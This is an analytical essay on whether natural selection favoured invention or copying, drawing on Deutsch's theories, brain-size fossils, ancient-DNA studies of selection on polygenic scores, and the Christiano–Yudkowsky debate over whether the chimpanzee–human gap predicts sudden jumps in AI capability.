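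There is little independent evidence that early societies punished invention, since a ban on new ideas would leave nothing for archaeologists to find. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm documented in *Hierarchy in the Forest* (1999) how living hunter-gatherers ridicule, shun or even kill people who try to dominate others. But trying to dominate others is different from inventing things, and many hunter-gatherers let children experiment freely with tools. The Mapuche farmers who hid good harvests for fear of envy fit Deutsch's theory better. None of these groups is a reliable guide to how people lived 200,000 years ago.

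Deutsch argues that if early societies did punish novelty, this would have favoured creative people, because pleasing others meant working out exactly what they expected. Skyvington (2011), in *Standing still requires creative effort*, quotes his conclusion that "it requires creativity to thrive in a static society" and compares this to a track cyclist's effort to balance a stationary bicycle.

But a more creative person may also be more tempted to try something new. Suppose creative people learn their culture better and therefore raise 3 per cent more children than their less creative neighbours. If 10 per cent of the creative people break a rule and raise half as many children as a result, creative people average about 2 per cent fewer children than their neighbours. If only 2 per cent break a rule, they average about 2 per cent more. Punishing novelty could therefore have selected for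 creativity or against it, depending on how many creative people broke the rules.

### Could inventing have paid without leaving a trace?

Deutsch's case against selection for inventing relies on the absence of lasting innovations. But selection could also have favoured people who solved everyday problems, such as tracking a wounded antelope. Someone who solved one such problem a month for twenty years would have solved 240, and archaeologists would find no trace of those solutions.

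In the 2019 essay, Deutsch replies that if people had commonly used thinking for anything except imitation, they would sometimes have innovated by accident, each innovation would have created opportunities for others, and progress would have been exponential. However, most everyday solutions work only once. A hunter who works out where an antelope went has to start again next time, because the antelope will go somewhere else. Even reusable solutions may be lost, especially in small populations.

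In the Sana interview, Deutsch says early people thought almost entirely about what others were doing and what others wanted from them, and only very occasionally about problems like how to stop the campfire going out so quickly. We have no evidence of how early people divided their thoughts, so this claim follows from his theory but doesn't support it.

Creativity could have had uses other than inventing and copying. In *The Creative Neurons* (2021), the anthropologist Mark Flinn proposes that it evolved for imagining how social situations might develop. Someone who can foresee a quarrel, an alliance or a betrayal gains an advantage without making anything. So even if slow technological change showed that selection did not favour inventing tools, it would not show that selection favoured copying. To show that, Deutsch needs his argument about learning, which is most convincing for language.

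### Would artificial people innovate?

In "Creative Blocks" (2012), an essay for the magazine *Aeon*, Deutsch applied his view of creativity to AI. An artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be a program that could create explanations as people do, and he considers such a program a person. He regards trying to shackle its thinking as slavery, according to *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's summary of one of his talks. Because an AGI could choose and revise its own values, it would be dangerous in the way that people are. Deutsch's remedy is to give it rights and a place in an open society.

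These claims depend on Deutsch's view that anything able to create explanations does so in fundamentally the same way, not on why creativity evolved. He bases his claim that AGIs could never have ideas beyond human understanding on the theory of computation instead. Any universal computer can run any program that another can, given enough time and memory. Deutsch thinks the brain is such a computer, and that technology can make up for its limited speed and memory.

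Critics object that being able to run a program doesn't mean being able to find it. A commenter on *Book Review* points out that someone else gives a computer its program, but a person has to create an explanation. In a Dwarkesh Podcast interview, the host notes that more than a fifth of American adults are at the lowest level of a literacy survey, where people may be unable to total a bank deposit slip. He asks whether they could have invented quantum computing. If everyone who can explain anything can explain everything, Deutsch has to attribute such differences to what people know and want, or to brain damage. That account is hard to disprove, but it makes universality a poor guide to what anyone will achieve in a lifetime.

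Speed is a bigger problem for Deutsch's view that AGIs would have no special advantage. He agreed in the Sana interview that a pure mathematician who thought ten times as fast would think ten times as much, though an astronomer would still have to wait three years for data from a satellite. He answered that people can use faster hardware too. But a faster computer would not speed up a person's brain, although it could speed up all of an AGI's thinking. Unless people find a way to speed up their brains, AGIs could pull ahead even if we can think any thought they can.

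The interviewers also asked whether a billion copies of Deutsch would be a great advantage. He said that two might be, but that copies would compete for the same work, and that people are economically valuable because they differ. He underrates what copies could do, because a billion identical researchers could start on a billion different problems and would soon know different things. He also said that an AGI would own its computer and have to pay for another before copying itself, but that depends on the law recognising the AGI as a person.

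Deutsch told Sana that large language models are useful but "almost the opposite" of AGI. He expects the first sign of AGI to be a theory that explains creativity, rather than an impressive machine. Yet according to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, he would accept a model as generally intelligent if it solved quantum gravity and explained why it had chosen that problem. AI systems have since solved famous open problems in mathematics, though people usually chose the problems. Either such discoveries do not require creativity in Deutsch's sense, or programs can acquire some of that creativity before anyone explains what it is.

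Deutsch also argues in "Creative Blocks" that the information needed for creativity must lie in the relatively few differences between human and chimpanzee DNA. A commenter on *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet* replies that creativity may need several components, and chimpanzees may already have all but one. The genetic difference would then be small, but a programmer starting without a chimpanzee's abilities would have far more to build.

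His claim that culture would decide whether AGIs innovate depends on prehistory more than his other claims do. He argues that early cultures diverted creativity into conformity, which prevented an explosion of innovation when people first began to think, and that the same could happen to AGIs. He writes that if developers evolved AGIs in a virtual world, nobody would know how to prevent a static culture from forming there.

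For this comparison to work, early people must have been able to innovate, and their cultures must have stopped them. If they instead lost inventions because their groups were small and isolated, AGIs in constant contact might not have the same problem. AGIs might also avoid the difficulty of learning from others that Deutsch thinks drove the evolution of creativity, because one machine can send another an exact copy of what it has learned. Conformity could still arise in other ways, such as developers rewarding only the answers they expected. Modern societies with equally capable people differ greatly in how much they innovate, which is enough reason to expect culture to affect AGIs. But only Deutsch's account of prehistory suggests that culture could almost stop their progress for hundreds of thousands of years.

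## What do fossils and DNA show about selection on the brain?

Theories of how inventiveness evolved disagree about what bigger brains were for, but they all have to explain the same growth. Hominin brains roughly tripled in three million years. Skulls record this fairly well, because the space inside a braincase is only slightly larger than the brain it held. These are approximate averages or ranges:

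| Species | When they lived | Brain volume (cm³) |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees | Today | 390 |
| *Australopithecus afarensis* | 3.9–2.9 million years ago | 450 |
| *Homo habilis* | 2.4–1.5 million years ago | 500–700 |
| Early *Homo erectus* | 1.9–1.5 million years ago | 550–900 |
| Later *Homo erectus* | 1 million–110,000 years ago | 900–1,200 |
| *Homo heidelbergensis* | 700,000–300,000 years ago | 1,200 |
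| Neanderthals | 400,000–40,000 years ago | 1,400 |
| Living humans | Today | 1,350 |

Some hominins kept small brains, so selection evidently did not favor larger brains everywhere. About 300,000 years ago, when *Homo sapiens* brains were already within today's size range, *Homo naledi* in South Africa had a brain of only about 460 to 610 cm³. *Homo floresiensis*, which lived on the Indonesian island of Flores until about 60,000 years ago, had a brain little bigger than a chimpanzee's.

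Most brain growth also came before stone tools became much more complex. By 600,000 years ago, some hominins had brains of 1,100 cm³ or more, so in proportional terms over four-fifths of the growth was complete. Over the same period, the most complicated toolmaking in Paige and Perreault's count went from six steps to seven. If bigger brains were making hominins more inventive, their stone tools from this period show little sign of it.

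### How much selection did it take?

Animal breeders predict how fast a trait will change with the breeder's equation:

R = h²S

S is the parents' average, counting each parent once for every surviving child, minus the average of their whole generation. The heritability, h², is the share of the variation in the trait that comes from genetic differences parents reliably pass on. R is the change in the average from one generation to the next. If the average brain is 1,000 cm³, the parents average 1,010 and the heritability is one-half, their children will average 1,005. At 5 cm³ per generation, the average brain could grow from 450 to 1,350 cm³ in 180 generations, or 4,500 years.

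Hominins took far longer, so the average selection on brain size must have been very weak. Among living people, the standard deviation of brain volume, which measures how much individuals differ, is about 10 per cent of the average. On a logarithmic scale, where equal percentage changes count equally, a tripling of brain volume is about 11 standard deviations. Three million years is 120,000 generations, so the average change was about 1/11,000 of a standard deviation per generation. If the heritability was one-half, people with brains one standard deviation above average needed to raise only about 0.02 per cent more children than average, or one extra child in every 5,500.

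Although this selection is very weak, chance alone is unlikely to explain a change of eleven standard deviations. In a population with 10,000 breeding adults and the same heritability, random changes would typically move the average by only about 2.4 standard deviations in 120,000 generations, and they would be as likely to shrink the brain as to enlarge it.

The average is a poor guide to how strong selection was at any particular time. Suppose brains grew only in ten bursts of 100 generations each. Selection during the bursts would have to be 120 times as strong, so people with brains one standard deviation above average would raise about 2.2 per cent more children. Each burst would last 2,500 years, which is too short to detect with a few skulls whose dates may be wrong by tens of thousands of years. Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged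 from within-species encephalization*, found that brains grew gradually within species instead of jumping whenever a new species appeared. But a series of short bursts could look gradual over several hundred thousand years.

Weak selection on brain size is also compatible with thinking having been valuable. An adult's brain makes up about 2 per cent of body weight but accounts for about 20 per cent of the body's energy use at rest. If a slightly larger brain helped a hominin find 3 per cent more food but used almost all of that extra food, the net advantage would be tiny even though the extra ability was valuable. This complicates arguments, such as Yudkowsky's, that use the growth of the brain to estimate returns to cognition.

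### What were bigger brains for?

The extra brain tissue must have brought some benefit that made up for the energy it used. One explanation is that bigger brains made hominins better at getting food, by helping them remember where fruit ripens, dig up buried roots or track animals. *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality* (2017), by Alex DeCasien and colleagues, compared more than 140 primate species and found that fruit-eaters had about 25 per cent more brain tissue than leaf-eaters of the same body weight. This result fits the food explanation, because leaves are easy to find. Another possibility is that a richer diet simply provided enough energy to support a larger brain.

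The anthropologist Robin Dunbar argues that the main challenge was other people. In *Neocortex size as a constraint on group size in primates* (1992), he found that primates with a larger neocortex, the brain's outer layer, relative to the rest of the brain live in larger groups, where there are more relationships to keep track of. Extending the pattern to humans gives a group size of about 150. But when Patrik Lindenfors and colleagues repeated the calculation in *'Dunbar's number' deconstructed* (2021), the margins of error together spanned 2 to 520 people. DeCasien and colleagues also found that group size did not predict brain size once they took diet into account.

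Geoffrey Miller argues that the human brain is partly an ornament, like a peacock's tail. In his view, a brain that is good at stories, jokes and music is attractive partly because only a healthy person can develop and maintain one. Ornaments produced by mate choice often differ greatly between the sexes, but men's brains are only about a tenth larger than women's, and men's bodies are larger too. Miller responds that both sexes were choosy. It is still hard to explain why brains grew so much in one lineage of apes without a separate reason why our ancestors in particular began to choose partners for their wit.

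The need to find food is the most likely of these pressures to have favoured useful inventions, though neighbours could have copied many of those inventions.

The cultural brain hypothesis holds that brains grew mainly to store and manage what animals learned, alone or from others. Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues (2018) tested it in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* with a simulation in which each animal inherits a brain size and a tendency to learn alone or from others. A larger brain holds more knowledge, which helps the animal survive, but the extra tissue makes survival harder. Where others already know a great deal, a larger brain can store enough of that knowledge to outweigh this disadvantage. Animals with larger brains then leave more knowledge for the next generation to learn, which can favor larger brains again.

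This gives Dunbar's pattern another explanation. Larger groups contain more knowledge worth copying, so brain size and group size can rise together even if nobody needs a large brain to keep track of relationships. The simulation also produced longer childhoods, which give the young more time to learn. The runaway cycle that may have occurred in humans arose only under a narrow range of conditions, including accurate copying and ancestors who were already fairly good at learning on their own. If the hypothesis is right, selection mainly favoured learning from others.

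### Brains without selection for brains

Mauricio González-Forero and Andy Gardner tried to measure how much each kind of challenge contributed. In *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution* (2018), they modelled how a woman divides her energy between her brain, her reproductive tissue and the rest of her body as she grows. The brain learns skills, which she uses to get more energy. They varied the mix of challenges and calculated which brain and body sizes would evolve. The mix that best reproduced human sizes was:

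- 60 per cent ecological challenges, such as finding food alone.
- 30 per cent cooperative challenges, such as finding food with others.
- 10 per cent competition between groups.

In González-Forero and Gardner's model, competition between individuals contributed almost nothing to the growth of the human brain. Cooperation tended to make brains smaller, because people could rely on each other's brains. Human-sized brains evolved only if people who were already very skilled still benefited from gaining more skill. González-Forero and Gardner suggest that culture may have made this possible by giving people more to learn.

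The model is evidence against the view that social scheming drove brain growth, but its percentages depend on assumptions about how much energy brains use and how skills bring in energy. They are the mix that fits best under those assumptions and do not come from records of what early humans did. An "ecological challenge" also covers both inventing a trap and learning from a parent how to make one, so the 60 per cent does not measure selection for inventing.

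*Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* (González-Forero, 2024) extended the model. The new version started from brain and body sizes like those of *Australopithecus* and reproduced those of seven hominin species without direct selection for larger brains. Selection instead favoured women with a larger number of mature ovarian follicles, the structures that release eggs. Genes that increased the number of follicles late in development also produced larger brains, provided people faced difficult ecological challenges and apparently had cumulative culture.

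In the model, a larger brain can still help a woman learn skills that provide energy for the rest of her body. "Direct selection" here means only the effect of brain size on reproduction when every other trait, including the number of follicles, stays the same. One could reasonably say that selection favoured the brain for what it did and that the follicles were how the benefit reached the next generation. The result is still a reason not to assume that a trait grew for a purpose, because a trait can triple in size through the way bodies develop, even if selection acts directly on something else.

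Mark Grabowski reached almost the opposite conclusion in *Bigger brains led to bigger bodies?* (2016), arguing that selection for larger brains may have enlarged hominin bodies as a by-product. The two models make different assumptions about how brain and body develop together, and skulls alone can't show which is right.

### What living people's DNA shows

DNA could in principle show in more detail what selection favoured, but it doesn't survive from the time when brains were growing fastest. *10000 years of human evolution reveals natural selection is accelerating* (Whalen, 2026) quotes the Harvard geneticist David Reich, who calls the period between one and two million years ago the most important in human evolution and accepts that ancient DNA cannot reach that far back.

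The DNA of living people preserves some evidence from later periods. When a very useful mutation spreads quickly, nearly everyone ends up with a copy from one recent ancestor, along with the DNA on either side of it. Geneticists call this a selective sweep. In a 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast interview, David Reich describes a search for sweeps that he and colleagues, led by Swapan Mallick, published in 2016. They looked for places in the genome where nearly all living people share an ancestor from the past 100,000 or 200,000 years. In the DNA they could examine, they found no place where that shared ancestor lived more recently than 400,000 to 500,000 years ago.

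This is a serious problem for Klein's theory that a change in the brain made modern behaviour possible about 50,000 years ago, at least if the change was a single mutation that everyone now carries. It doesn't rule out a change involving many genes because, as Reich points out, small shifts in the frequency of hundreds of variants could have altered the average mind without any of them sweeping through the population.

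The way people spread around the world suggests that the ability to farm is old. Reich dates the common ancestors of almost everyone alive to around 70,000 years ago. Their descendants settled in the Middle East, East Asia, New Guinea and the Americas, and some in each place began farming within the past 12,000 years. Either people had the necessary abilities before these populations separated, or the abilities evolved independently several times. The first explanation is simpler, and it means that people could have had the abilities for 40,000 to 60,000 years before they began to farm. Reich thinks the delay may have been as long as 300,000 years.

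### Ten thousand years of ancient DNA

Much better evidence exists for the time since farming began. *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, by Akbari, Perry and colleagues (*Nature*, April 2026), analysed DNA from 15,836 people who lived in Europe and the Near East over the past 18,000 years, along with 6,438 modern people. The data for 10,016 of the ancient people were new.

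A gene variant can become more common without selection when people who carry it move into an area. About 4,500 years ago, for example, herders from the steppe north of the Black and Caspian Seas migrated into Europe and contributed 40 to 80 per cent of the ancestry of later populations. This changed the frequency of almost every variant, whether or not it was useful.

Akbari and colleagues dealt with this by measuring how closely each person was related to every other. They then asked whether knowing when people lived helped predict which variants they carried, beyond what their relatedness already predicted. For each variant, they fitted the equation

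ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *α* + *st* + *g*

where *p* is the variant's frequency, *α* is a constant, *t* is time in units of two generations, and *g* is the part that relatedness explains. The selection coefficient *s* measures any steady push in one direction. Reich compares the data to an archipelago of small populations, each isolated for a few centuries between migrations. If a variant becomes more common on island after island, selection is the likely cause.

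The raw test produced too many positive results, so Akbari and colleagues calibrated it against studies of living people. Variants with stronger signs of selection were more likely to affect some trait measured in UK Biobank, a large British health database. This likelihood rose to about five times that of a random variant and then levelled off. They set their threshold there, reasoning that if many variants beyond that point were false positives, the proportion of genuine results would have kept rising, and the likelihood with it. Of the processes they simulated, only selection in a consistent direction produced this pattern.

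Akbari and colleagues found 479 places in the genome where selection was more than 99 per cent likely. No previous study of ancient DNA from this region had found more than 21. The typical selection coefficient, excluding a group of immune genes that they analysed separately, was 0.86 per cent, which is enough to take a variant from 10 per cent of the population's gene copies to about a third in 10,000 years. They estimate that at least 3,800 variants were under selection, most of them too weakly to identify with confidence. Yet selection in a consistent direction accounted for only about 2 per cent of changes in frequency. The rest came from chance, migration and selection that varied in direction.

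Many of the clearest cases of selection involve disease. A variant that greatly raises the risk of coeliac disease rose in frequency from almost zero to about 20 per cent in 4,000 years, presumably because it protected people against some infection. Another variant, which makes tuberculosis much more dangerous, became more common until about 3,000 years ago and then declined.

### Shifts in predictors of cognitive performance

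Thousands of genetic variants influence most mental traits, each very slightly. Geneticists estimate each variant's effect by comparing the DNA of large numbers of living people. Adding up the effects of all the variants a person carries gives a polygenic score, which predicts the trait, usually not very accurately. Akbari and colleagues calculated these scores for ancient people and tested whether the scores changed steadily over time, after correcting for ancestry. The table shows some of the results.

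| What the score predicts today | Change per 10,000 years, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Household income | +1.12 |
| Walking pace | +0.87 |
| Intelligence test results | +0.74 |
| Years of schooling | +0.63 |
| Schizophrenia | −0.74 |
| Body fat percentage | −1.04 |
| Brain volume | No detectable change |

The intelligence score rose much faster than brain size, which had earlier grown by an average of about 0.04 standard deviations per 10,000 years. If the score's rise had continued at the same speed for three million years, it would have totaled more than 200 standard deviations. The comparison is rough, since a standard deviation in a genetic score isn't the same as one in the trait itself, but it shows how misleading a long-run average can be about short periods.

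The score's rise of 0.74 standard deviations predicts a much smaller rise in intelligence. If the score explains 5 per cent of the differences in test results, a plausible figure for such scores, the predicted rise in the results is 0.17 standard deviations, or about 2.5 IQ points. The real genetic change could be larger, because the score misses many variants that may also have shifted. It could also be smaller, or in something other than intelligence. In the interview, the host Dwarkesh Patel treats a rise of one standard deviation as moving the average person to about the 85th percentile, which is true of the score but not of intelligence.

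Akbari and colleagues interpret their results cautiously. They estimated the variants' effects from people in industrialised societies, and nobody knows how the same variants affected Bronze Age farmers, who never took tests or went to school. Many of the variants that raise the scores for intelligence, income and schooling also lower the risk of traits connected with type 2 diabetes, so selection may have acted on metabolism, with the effect on test results as a by-product.

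Another result seems to conflict with the shifts. Among the variants with the clearest signs of selection, those affecting the blood, immunity and inflammation were over-represented more than fivefold, but Akbari and colleagues detected no over-representation for behavioural, mental or psychiatric traits. They explain that a few variants have large effects on immunity, whereas selection on mental traits is spread across so many variants that hardly any stand out. For example, the decline in the schizophrenia score remains detectable until one removes the 825 regions of the genome that contribute most to it. This explanation is reasonable, but it means that the evidence for selection on mental traits depends on adding up many very small effects.

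### Can we trust the scores?

Small effects have misled geneticists before. If taller populations happen to carry certain variants more often, a study that mixes populations may wrongly conclude that those variants make people taller. Each error is tiny, but together they can add up to a convincing trend. For years, many researchers believed that selection had strongly affected height in Europeans. In *How population stratification led to a decade of sensationally false genetic findings*, published in The Infinitesimal, the statistical geneticist Sasha Gusev recounts that two papers in 2019 showed this error explained all or nearly all of the apparent selection.

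Akbari and colleagues tested their method on height and found an extremely strong trend that disappeared when they corrected for ancestry. They also recalculated the schooling score using effects estimated in East Asia, where the same mistakes about European ancestry could not occur, and found the rise again. When they used effects estimated by comparing members of the same family, the score still rose, but the evidence was much weaker, with results that would arise by chance about once in 35 to 60 attempts.

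The East Asian check makes it unlikely that the shift is simply an error, but it doesn't show what the variants do. Coop and Przeworski (2022), in *A reply to Harden*, object to the assumption that every variant associated with schooling works through the student's own brain. Some may affect how parents bring up their children, for instance. Akbari and colleagues tried to separate the variants that affect schooling through cognitive ability from those that affect it in other ways. The scores for both had risen, and the difference between them was not statistically significant.

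The anthropologist John Hawks has argued since 2007 that human evolution has sped up, but he considers the polygenic scores the most controversial part of the study. He explains in *How human evolution has been speeding up* that the variants geneticists measure are often only markers for nearby variants that have the effect. The connection between marker and cause can differ in another population, including an ancient one, so a score that works in Britain today may be a poor guide to people who lived 8,000 years ago. Reich says in the interview that European hunter-gatherers score about three standard deviations below modern people on the predictor of cognitive performance. That gap is hard to believe as a literal measure of ability, because it would make nearly all of them less able than almost anyone alive today, yet they survived by hunting and gathering in Ice Age Europe and its aftermath.

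Hawks also notes that the method assumes selection of constant strength, so it can miss variants that were useful only for a time. Researchers disagree even about how common strong selection has been. The Infinitesimal's *Where are the recent selective sweeps?* emphasises that few places in the genome show strong selection in the past 5,000 years, and describes well-known cases, such as the Tibetans' adaptation to high altitude, as exceptionally rare. This view is closer to that of Akbari and colleagues than it seems, since they attribute so little of the total change to selection.

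The study follows one region through time and does not rank living populations. The biologist Jerry Coyne points out in *Andrew Sullivan on the ideological erosion of science* (Why Evolution Is True, 2024) that evidence of selection on a trait within one population can't show that differences between populations have a genetic cause. Other regions may have changed in similar ways. Barton, Rohland and colleagues, in *Convergent natural selection at both ends of Eurasia* (2026), applied the same method to 1,862 ancient people from East Eurasia. They found 40 clear signs of selection, and the pattern of selection was very similar in the two regions for single variants and complex traits.

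### When did the shift happen?

Reich says that selection on the genetic predictor of intelligence test results was strongest between about 4,000 and 2,000 years ago, when the predictor was rising by two standard deviations per 10,000 years. That rate would add about 0.4 standard deviations in 2,000 years, or over half of the total increase. Reich and colleagues found no sign of selection on the predictor in the past 2,000 years.

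These dates make the shift a poor explanation for the start of farming thousands of years earlier. Farming may instead have caused the shift, as crowded settlements, new diseases and new ways of earning a living changed which genes were useful. Hawks adds that larger populations produced more new mutations for selection to act on. Reich doubts that population size was important for traits such as these, because people already had enough genetic variation to change quickly in a new environment.

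Reich also doubts that selection favoured intelligence itself. The variants that predict schooling also predict wealth, walking pace, body fat and the age at which women have their first child. Reich suggests, while calling the idea speculative, that these variants affect something like planning or the willingness to wait for a reward, which may help people raise more children in some conditions and fewer in others. In Iceland, the average genetic score for schooling fell by about a tenth of a standard deviation in the twentieth century, but the fall disappears when researchers account for the age at which women had children.

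### Would any of this have favoured inventors?

None of these measures isolates inventiveness. Among living people, brain volume has a correlation of only about 0.2 even with scores on cognitive tests, so differences in volume account for around 4 per cent of the variation in scores. The tests consist of problems that somebody else has chosen and already knows how to answer, whereas an inventor often has to notice the problem first.

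Comparing species doesn't separate inventing from copying either. For *Social intelligence, innovation, and enhanced brain size in primates* (2002), Simon Reader and Kevin Laland collected hundreds of published reports of primates inventing new behaviour or learning from one another. Species with relatively larger brain regions for complex thought had more reports of both. Species that often invented also tended to copy often. Selection for either ability could therefore have increased the other, or selection for some third ability could have increased both.

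Recent selection may even have reduced one kind of creative capacity. In *Polygenic risk scores for schizophrenia and bipolar disorder predict creativity* (2015), Robert Power and colleagues found that members of Icelandic societies for artists, writers, musicians, actors and dancers had slightly higher genetic scores for both disorders than other people. In West Eurasia, those scores have been falling for 10,000 years. Reich speculates that people with milder forms of these traits may once have had an advantage as visionaries or shamans. The Icelandic association is very weak, and joining an artists' society is a poor measure of whether someone could have invented a better snare. Still, the example shows that a rise in the genetic predictor of test results need not mean a rise in creative capacity.

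Patel asked whether weak selection for intelligence means that much more of it is possible, including in AI systems, which don't have to spend energy on an immune system. Reich replied that many traits, including height, could go above the human average, but that pushing any of them further would probably mean sacrificing something else. His answer was about intelligence, and a direct test of selection for inventiveness would need a genetic predictor of inventing, separate from memory and skill at copying.

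## Does the gap between chimpanzees and humans predict a jump in AI?

The human brain is about three and a half times as large as a chimpanzee's. Our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees roughly six million years ago, so the difference arose in little more than 1 per cent of the time that animals have had brains. Chimpanzees crack nuts with stones and fish for termites with stems, but they have almost no other technology, whereas humans have walked on the Moon. A modest change to an ape's brain therefore seems to have produced an enormous increase in ability.

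Many people who expect AI to improve suddenly rely on this comparison. Developers have often more than tripled the computing power behind their largest models in less than a year. If AI responds to more computing power as ape brains seem to have responded to greater size, developers could go from a system of little practical use to one that outperforms people at nearly everything in the time it takes to train a new model. Christiano rejects this conclusion, but he accepts that the comparison would support it if evolution had been selecting largely for technological skill.

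Comparing living chimpanzees with humans makes the change look more sudden than it was. Chimpanzees are our cousins, not our ancestors, and every species between our common ancestor and us is extinct. If *Homo erectus*, which made handaxes and had a brain between a chimpanzee's and ours in size, were still alive, human abilities would look less like a leap. Spacecraft are also a poor measure of what the larger brain achieved by itself, because they depend on knowledge that built up later. People 300,000 years ago had brains of modern size, and their fire and stone points fixed to handles put them far ahead of any ape. Still, the difference between a stone-tipped spear and the stems chimpanzees use to fish for termites is large for such a short period of evolution, and anyone who expects smooth progress has to explain it.

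### Christiano's reply

Christiano expects AI to improve smoothly because it is easier to build a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself. Before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, someone will probably have built a slightly less capable one, which will already have changed the world. Humans look like an exception, since no other ape had technology only slightly worse than ours.

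He attributes the exception to what evolution was selecting for. A chimpanzee's survival and breeding depend only a little on the abilities that make humans powerful. Because selection was not improving those abilities, a few simple changes might have made chimpanzees much better at designing tools or accumulating culture. The value of a skill can also change quickly as an animal and its surroundings change. Once technology and culture began to affect reproduction, selection could have made many easy improvements in a short time. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (Ngo, 2020) quotes this explanation at length before criticising it.

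Something similar happens with products. For years nobody designed mobile phones as torches, and their screens gave only a feeble light. Then manufacturers added a bright flash for taking photographs, and phones became many times better as torches from one model to the next. A graph of torch brightness alone would show a sudden leap, even if phones as a whole were improving steadily.

Christiano does not expect a similar jump in the usefulness of AI, because developers are optimizing for usefulness. He grants that a single training process often shifts suddenly from not improving a skill to improving it, but he does not think the field as a whole does.

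He adds that evolution cannot select for skills because they will matter to an animal's distant descendants. It also acts on individuals, whereas much of the benefit of human intelligence goes to groups. Someone who passes knowledge on to the next generation gains almost nothing by it, like the hunter who invents a snare that all the neighbours copy.

This is a better explanation of weak selection for inventing and teaching than of weak selection for copying. A young chimpanzee that learns to crack nuts by watching its mother eats the nuts itself. If better copying would have helped chimpanzees, selection should have favoured better copiers even without a benefit to the group. Perhaps chimpanzees had too little worth copying, or better copying was hard to evolve. In either case, a change in what selection favoured would explain less of the rise of humans than Christiano supposes.

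Christiano's argument also depends on selection becoming stronger later. According to *Changing selection pressures argument*, a wiki entry on the debate, selection in our lineage turned towards scientific ability or the accumulation of culture. That is plausible for culture, since people who learned well from others kept much of the benefit. It is doubtful for invention, because inventors still didn't keep much of the benefit after our ancestors became human. If selection never strongly favoured invention, human inventiveness was a by-product of something else. Christiano can still say that an ability may improve suddenly when it isn't selected for. But such a powerful by-product would also suggest, as Yudkowsky believes, that a mind built for one set of tasks can be good at very different ones.

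### How much can one example show?

Christiano also argues that if evolution neglected technology for a long time and then started to favour it, a gap like the one between chimpanzees and humans could appear even if intelligence normally improves smoothly. If we gave this change in selection a probability of *p* before looking at humans, then seeing the gap can multiply the odds that intelligence comes in jumps by at most 1/*p*.

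If *p* is one-half, the odds can at most double. Someone who initially put the chance of jumps at 20 per cent, or odds of one to four, should end up no higher than 33 per cent. If *p* is one-twentieth, the odds can rise by as much as twentyfold, and the same person could end up as high as 83 per cent.

Yudkowsky thinks *p* is low. In his 2021 comments, he objects that theories which explain away the few awkward cases often don't deserve much confidence in advance. That is a reasonable warning, but the first half of Christiano's story has independent support. Biologists with no interest in AI had already found that inventors often lose out to those who copy them, so it is not surprising that evolution selected only weakly for invention for a long time. The later change in selection is harder to predict, and it is the part that lowers *p*.

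### Yudkowsky's answer

Yudkowsky accepted in 2021 that ability should rise along at least a somewhat different curve if developers select for it directly. But he thinks the human case still shows what kinds of mind are possible. Nothing selected our ancestors for nuclear engineering. Natural selection works by adding genes, and not very many of them. If a fairly small number of changes to an ape opened up physics, chemistry and metallurgy together, for some designs "you move a bump and get a lump of capability out the other side".

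Christiano's account of selection may explain why evolution took so long to find such a design, but the design still exists, and AI developers might come across one too. Yudkowsky says Christiano argues from ignorance, showing that AI might develop differently from apes and then treating smooth progress as the default.

He also argues that a system can have nearly all the parts of a powerful technology without having much of its effect. An hour before the first nuclear pile became self-sustaining, it was close to that point but produced very little power. He says chimpanzees have at least 95 per cent of the brain technology that humans have, but less than 10 per cent of the impact.

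These examples show that a small change in design can have a large effect, but they are weaker evidence that the effect will come as a surprise. The change from ape to human was small by the standards of evolution, but it took about 240,000 generations, and species with intermediate brains lived for hundreds of thousands of years. Developers might need many steps to make an equivalent change, and they could test the system after each one.

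Christiano's better answer is that if general intelligence is very useful, developers will give up other things to get it as early as possible, so it will first appear in systems that are weak in other ways. Suppose that what a mind can achieve is its general reasoning multiplied by its other skills, such as memory and perception. Evolution raises the other skills to 100 while general reasoning stays at 0.01, so achievement is 1. When reasoning then rises to 1, achievement jumps to 100. A developer who wants achievement could raise reasoning to 1 while the other skills are still at 1. Achievement still jumps a hundredfold, but only from 0.01 to 1, and it then climbs to 100 as the other skills improve.

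Yudkowsky thinks it very plausible that general intelligence will arrive earlier in AI than in animals, but he doubts that the other skills will be weak by then. The first apes to think deeply could not write computer programs, do fast, exact arithmetic, inspect their own code or buy hardware to make their brains a hundred times larger. An AI might have all these advantages from the beginning. In the example, a developer who has already raised the other skills to 80 gets nearly the whole leap at once. So selecting for usefulness throughout makes progress smooth only if developers can get general reasoning early and add the other skills later.

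### Why do other animals have so little culture?

Ngo tested Christiano's argument by asking whether simple changes would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture. He put the probability at 50 per cent. In the comments on his essay, he defined a simple change as one that moderately strong selection could produce in perhaps 100,000 years, without a larger brain or better social skills.

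Ngo focused on culture because it is easier to imagine an early form of culture than an early form of science. Chimpanzees have fairly good memories and social skills, but they are poor at language, imitation and teaching. He considered three explanations and estimated how likely each was to be the most important.

| Why other animals lack advanced culture | Ngo's credence | What it suggests about AI |
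|---|---|---|
| Cultural skills are not very useful without better general and social skills | 40% | Usefulness may rise sharply once other skills are good enough |
| Selection did not directly favour cultural skills | 45% | Christiano's reply is sound |
| Cultural skills are too complex to evolve without better general and social skills | 15% | Developers may suddenly become able to add important skills |

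A small improvement in copying can make a skill last much longer, which supports the view that culture becomes useful quite suddenly. Culture may also become more useful as groups grow. If either is right, the jump came from the way abilities combine, and it would have happened even if evolution had selected for culture from the beginning.

The explanation that fits Christiano's argument is that culture takes more than one participant. Speaking is useless without a listener, listeners may be deceived, and speakers may get nothing in return for honest information. But Ngo pointed out that altruism faces similar obstacles, and many animals have overcome them, for example by starting with relatives. If chimpanzees could evolve altruism, it is odd that they did not evolve an early form of culture, which would have been even more useful. He still considered this explanation the most likely, because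 he could imagine people breeding chimpanzees for useful cultural skills within a few thousand years.

The evidence for the remaining explanation is harder to judge. Human infants' skill at learning language looks very sophisticated, and it may have relied on mental abilities that evolved earlier. Parrots can form words, but no nonhuman animal has anything close to a language.

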